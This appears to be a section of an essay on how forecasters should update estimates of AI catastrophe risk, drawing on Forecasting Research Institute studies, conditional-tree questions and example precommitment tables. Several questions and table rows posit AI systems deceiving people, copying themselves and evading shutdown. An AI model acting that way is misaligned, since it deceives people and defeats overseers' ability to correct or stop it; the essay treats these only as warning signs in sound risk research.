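A forecaster's good reputation isn't a reliable guide to the risk either. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters predicted threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reviews the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by 2025. On four questions about AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, while experts gave them 24.6%. But across all subjects the two groups were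 about equally accurate, and the most accurate individuals did not have noticeably higher or lower estimates of long-term risk. The 38 questions covered only a few years, so a link between accuracy and risk estimates could still appear later.

### Whether any outcome could count against the argument

Some critics say that people who argue AI will cause a catastrophe would keep making their arguments whatever happened. In late 2025, one critic posted on an online forum popular with people worried about AI, predicting how its members would react when the AI bubble burst. Some would claim they had been right all along, for example by saying that companies had held their systems back for safety reasons. Others would change the dates they had predicted and carry on as before.

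The critic's claim that AI could do little useful work for businesses looks dated a year later, but the prediction about excuses doesn't depend on it. The critic also called a bust highly probable and said it would be a strong sign that people had overestimated AI. But a bust is a strong sign only to people who thought it unlikely, so someone who was almost certain of one learns very little when it comes.

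In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a similar charge against Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. They write that the pair's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contains less evidence than its title would lead readers to expect. Another common complaint is that pessimists rarely make distinctive predictions about what should happen before the catastrophe, so there is nothing to check in advance.

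Pessimists can reply with the postponement argument, that a delay alone is no reason to lower eventual risk. This is sound as long as the news affects only the arrival date. It becomes an evasion if the person does any of these things:

- They leave their risk by a date unchanged too.
- They raised their eventual risk when AI progress sped up, but won't lower it when progress slows.
- They used early dates to argue for urgent action, and now say the dates never mattered.
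- They can't name anything that would make them think advanced AI less dangerous.

*The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, in Obsolete, reports that Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and other researchers were still worried after the disappointments of 2025. Their continued worry doesn't by itself show that they were making excuses, because one underwhelming model is little evidence about how dangerous advanced AI would be.

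It is easier to rule out that an interpretation of an event is an excuse when someone wrote it down beforehand. In *2026 Predictions*, Andrew Yoon expected a market correction or worse during 2026, but thought it wouldn't stop progress at the leading companies because data centre construction didn't seem to be the main limit on their research. Anyone who wrote this down in advance could justifiably keep their predicted arrival dates after the November crash, but would have to change them if the leading models then stopped improving for lack of compute.

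Some pessimists have also said what would reassure them, including rapid progress in understanding how neural networks work and good evidence that AI can't improve itself faster than the supply of chips grows. So their views are open to evidence, but such lists are hard to use without dates or numbers.

### Questions that would change people's estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to supply the dates and numbers. In 2023 it ran an eight-week project with 11 sceptics and 11 worried participants, described in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. Participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two groups closer together. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

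The study found no question that would bring the two groups much closer. Answering one of the best questions would close only about 5% of the gap on average, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between a typical pair. A strong question for both groups was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Questions about AI's near-term economic effects, and many about its measured abilities, were weak. An investment bust before 2030 would therefore probably not settle their disagreement.

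Both groups also said they would learn a lot from seeing their peers change their minds. Relying on peers' revisions is risky, because ten people who copy one another provide only one piece of evidence.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) describe a larger search for good questions. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, asking each for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then asked which earlier events would change that number, leaving out events with less than a 10% chance of happening. The interviews produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their estimate of the risk.

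McCaslin and colleagues ranked the questions by "value of information", which measures how much a person expects to learn from the answer. A question about an event that would multiply someone's estimate by ten has little value if the event almost certainly won't happen. Among questions due by 2030, the new questions were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting websites.

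The table shows the average factor by which people would multiply their estimated probability of extinction by 2100 if each event happened by 2030. The superforecasters' initial estimates averaged 0.25%, and those of a separate group of worried experts averaged 17%.

| Event by 2030 | Superforecasters | Worried experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems stop many people from voting, travelling or using their money | 13.4 | 1.9 |
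| A leading company's AI deceives people in a costly incident | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Experts judge that extinction-level pathogens will soon be feasible and fairly cheap | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| AI systems buy more than $1 million of goods a year by themselves | 1.0 | 1.6 |

Even a thirteenfold increase would take the superforecasters only to about 3%, far below where the experts began.

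The revenue question is directly relevant to an investment bust. On average, the superforecasters gave a "yes" a 33% chance. By conservation of expected evidence, a single person with exactly these numbers must cut their estimate by about three-quarters if revenue fails to keep doubling. But the result is fragile, because some people give stronger answers to everything, and once McCaslin and colleagues adjusted for this, the revenue question scored only about average.

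The samples were also tiny, with seven or eight superforecasters and four to six experts answering each question. Between July 2023 and early 2024, two superforecasters roughly quadrupled their estimates of extinction risk, perhaps because of the news or because they had thought about it more. Most of the events in the table would cause a smaller change than that.

Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened ten of the questions to the public. The institute moved on to a three-year panel, which it announced in *Introducing LEAP*. It later corrected that announcement, which had presented forecasts of what panellists would say in future as if they were ordinary probabilities. Anyone writing their own questions can make the same mistake.

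The panel shows whether people change their minds. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Nine months of news roughly halved the gap between the two groups, whereas eight weeks of argument in 2023 had barely moved either side. But the 2023 argument was about whether AI would be deadly, which is harder to agree on than whether it will be important.

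Benchmarks make poor long-term tests. In late 2025 the panel's median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%, the level forecast for 2030, soon after the survey closed.

### Writing the update down beforehand

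Forecasters can commit to an update by listing a few observations, a date for checking each one, and the estimates they would then adopt. The table below is an example for someone who puts the risk by 2040 at 10% and the eventual risk at 15%. The last two observations come from the State of AI Report, which publishes predictions each year and grades them the following year. The probabilities and revised estimates are illustrative.

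| Observation | Check | Chance | Risk by 2040 if yes / no | Eventual risk if yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stall that meets all three conditions for twelve months | End of 2028 | 30% | 6% / 11.7% | 14% / 15.4% |
| The five biggest cloud companies invest less in 2028 than in 2026 | Early 2029 | 25% | 8.5% / 10.5% | 15% / 15% |
| An AI team that sets its own agenda beats human-led model research with equal time and compute | Late 2027 | 40% | 12% / 8.7% | 15.5% / 14.7% |
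| A deployed AI agent copies itself elsewhere and keeps running after its original is shut down | Late 2027 | 20% | 12% / 9.5% | 19% / 14% |

Each row averages back to 10% and 15%, apart from rounding. The spending cut doesn't change this person's estimate of eventual risk because they expect it only to delay advanced AI. The escaped agent changes that estimate the most because it is evidence about how AI behaves, which matters whenever advanced AI arrives.

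The rows aren't independent, so the forecaster can't simply add up the changes if several things happen. McCaslin and colleagues dealt with this by asking superforecasters about all 16 combinations of four events, with probabilities that had to add up to 100%. For the stall and the spending cut, four combinations are enough:

| What happens | Chance | Risk by 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 10% | 5% |
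| Only the stall | 20% | 6.5% |
| Only the spending cut | 15% | 10.8% |
| Neither | 55% | 12% |

These figures match the first two rows of the larger table. A spending cut alone leaves the estimate slightly above 10%, because the forecaster has also learned that research didn't stall.

AI systems may not be reliable enough to supply the numbers for this update. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier on questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?", they did significantly worse, and specialists there still thought them weaker than top human forecasters at such questions. The best human and AI forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated AI. In summer 2026, for example, they gave it only a 5% chance of solving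 a Millennium Prize problem that year, but it solved one in November with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis described in the last section.

The table can't show what a policy would achieve. A spending cut lowers this person's estimate of the risk by 2040 partly because companies are more likely to cut spending when AI falls short of their expectations. A government that forced a cut while AI was doing well might reduce the risk by less. Astral Codex Ten reports that the institute is studying this difference with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

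Forecasters will sometimes have good reasons to depart from their table. For instance, if the leading companies agreed to slow down in 2027, the first row could come out as "yes" for reasons unrelated to the limits of automated research. A forecaster who makes an exception should write down the reason and the estimate they would otherwise have given. They should also ask whether they would have accepted the same reason for ignoring a result that went the other way.
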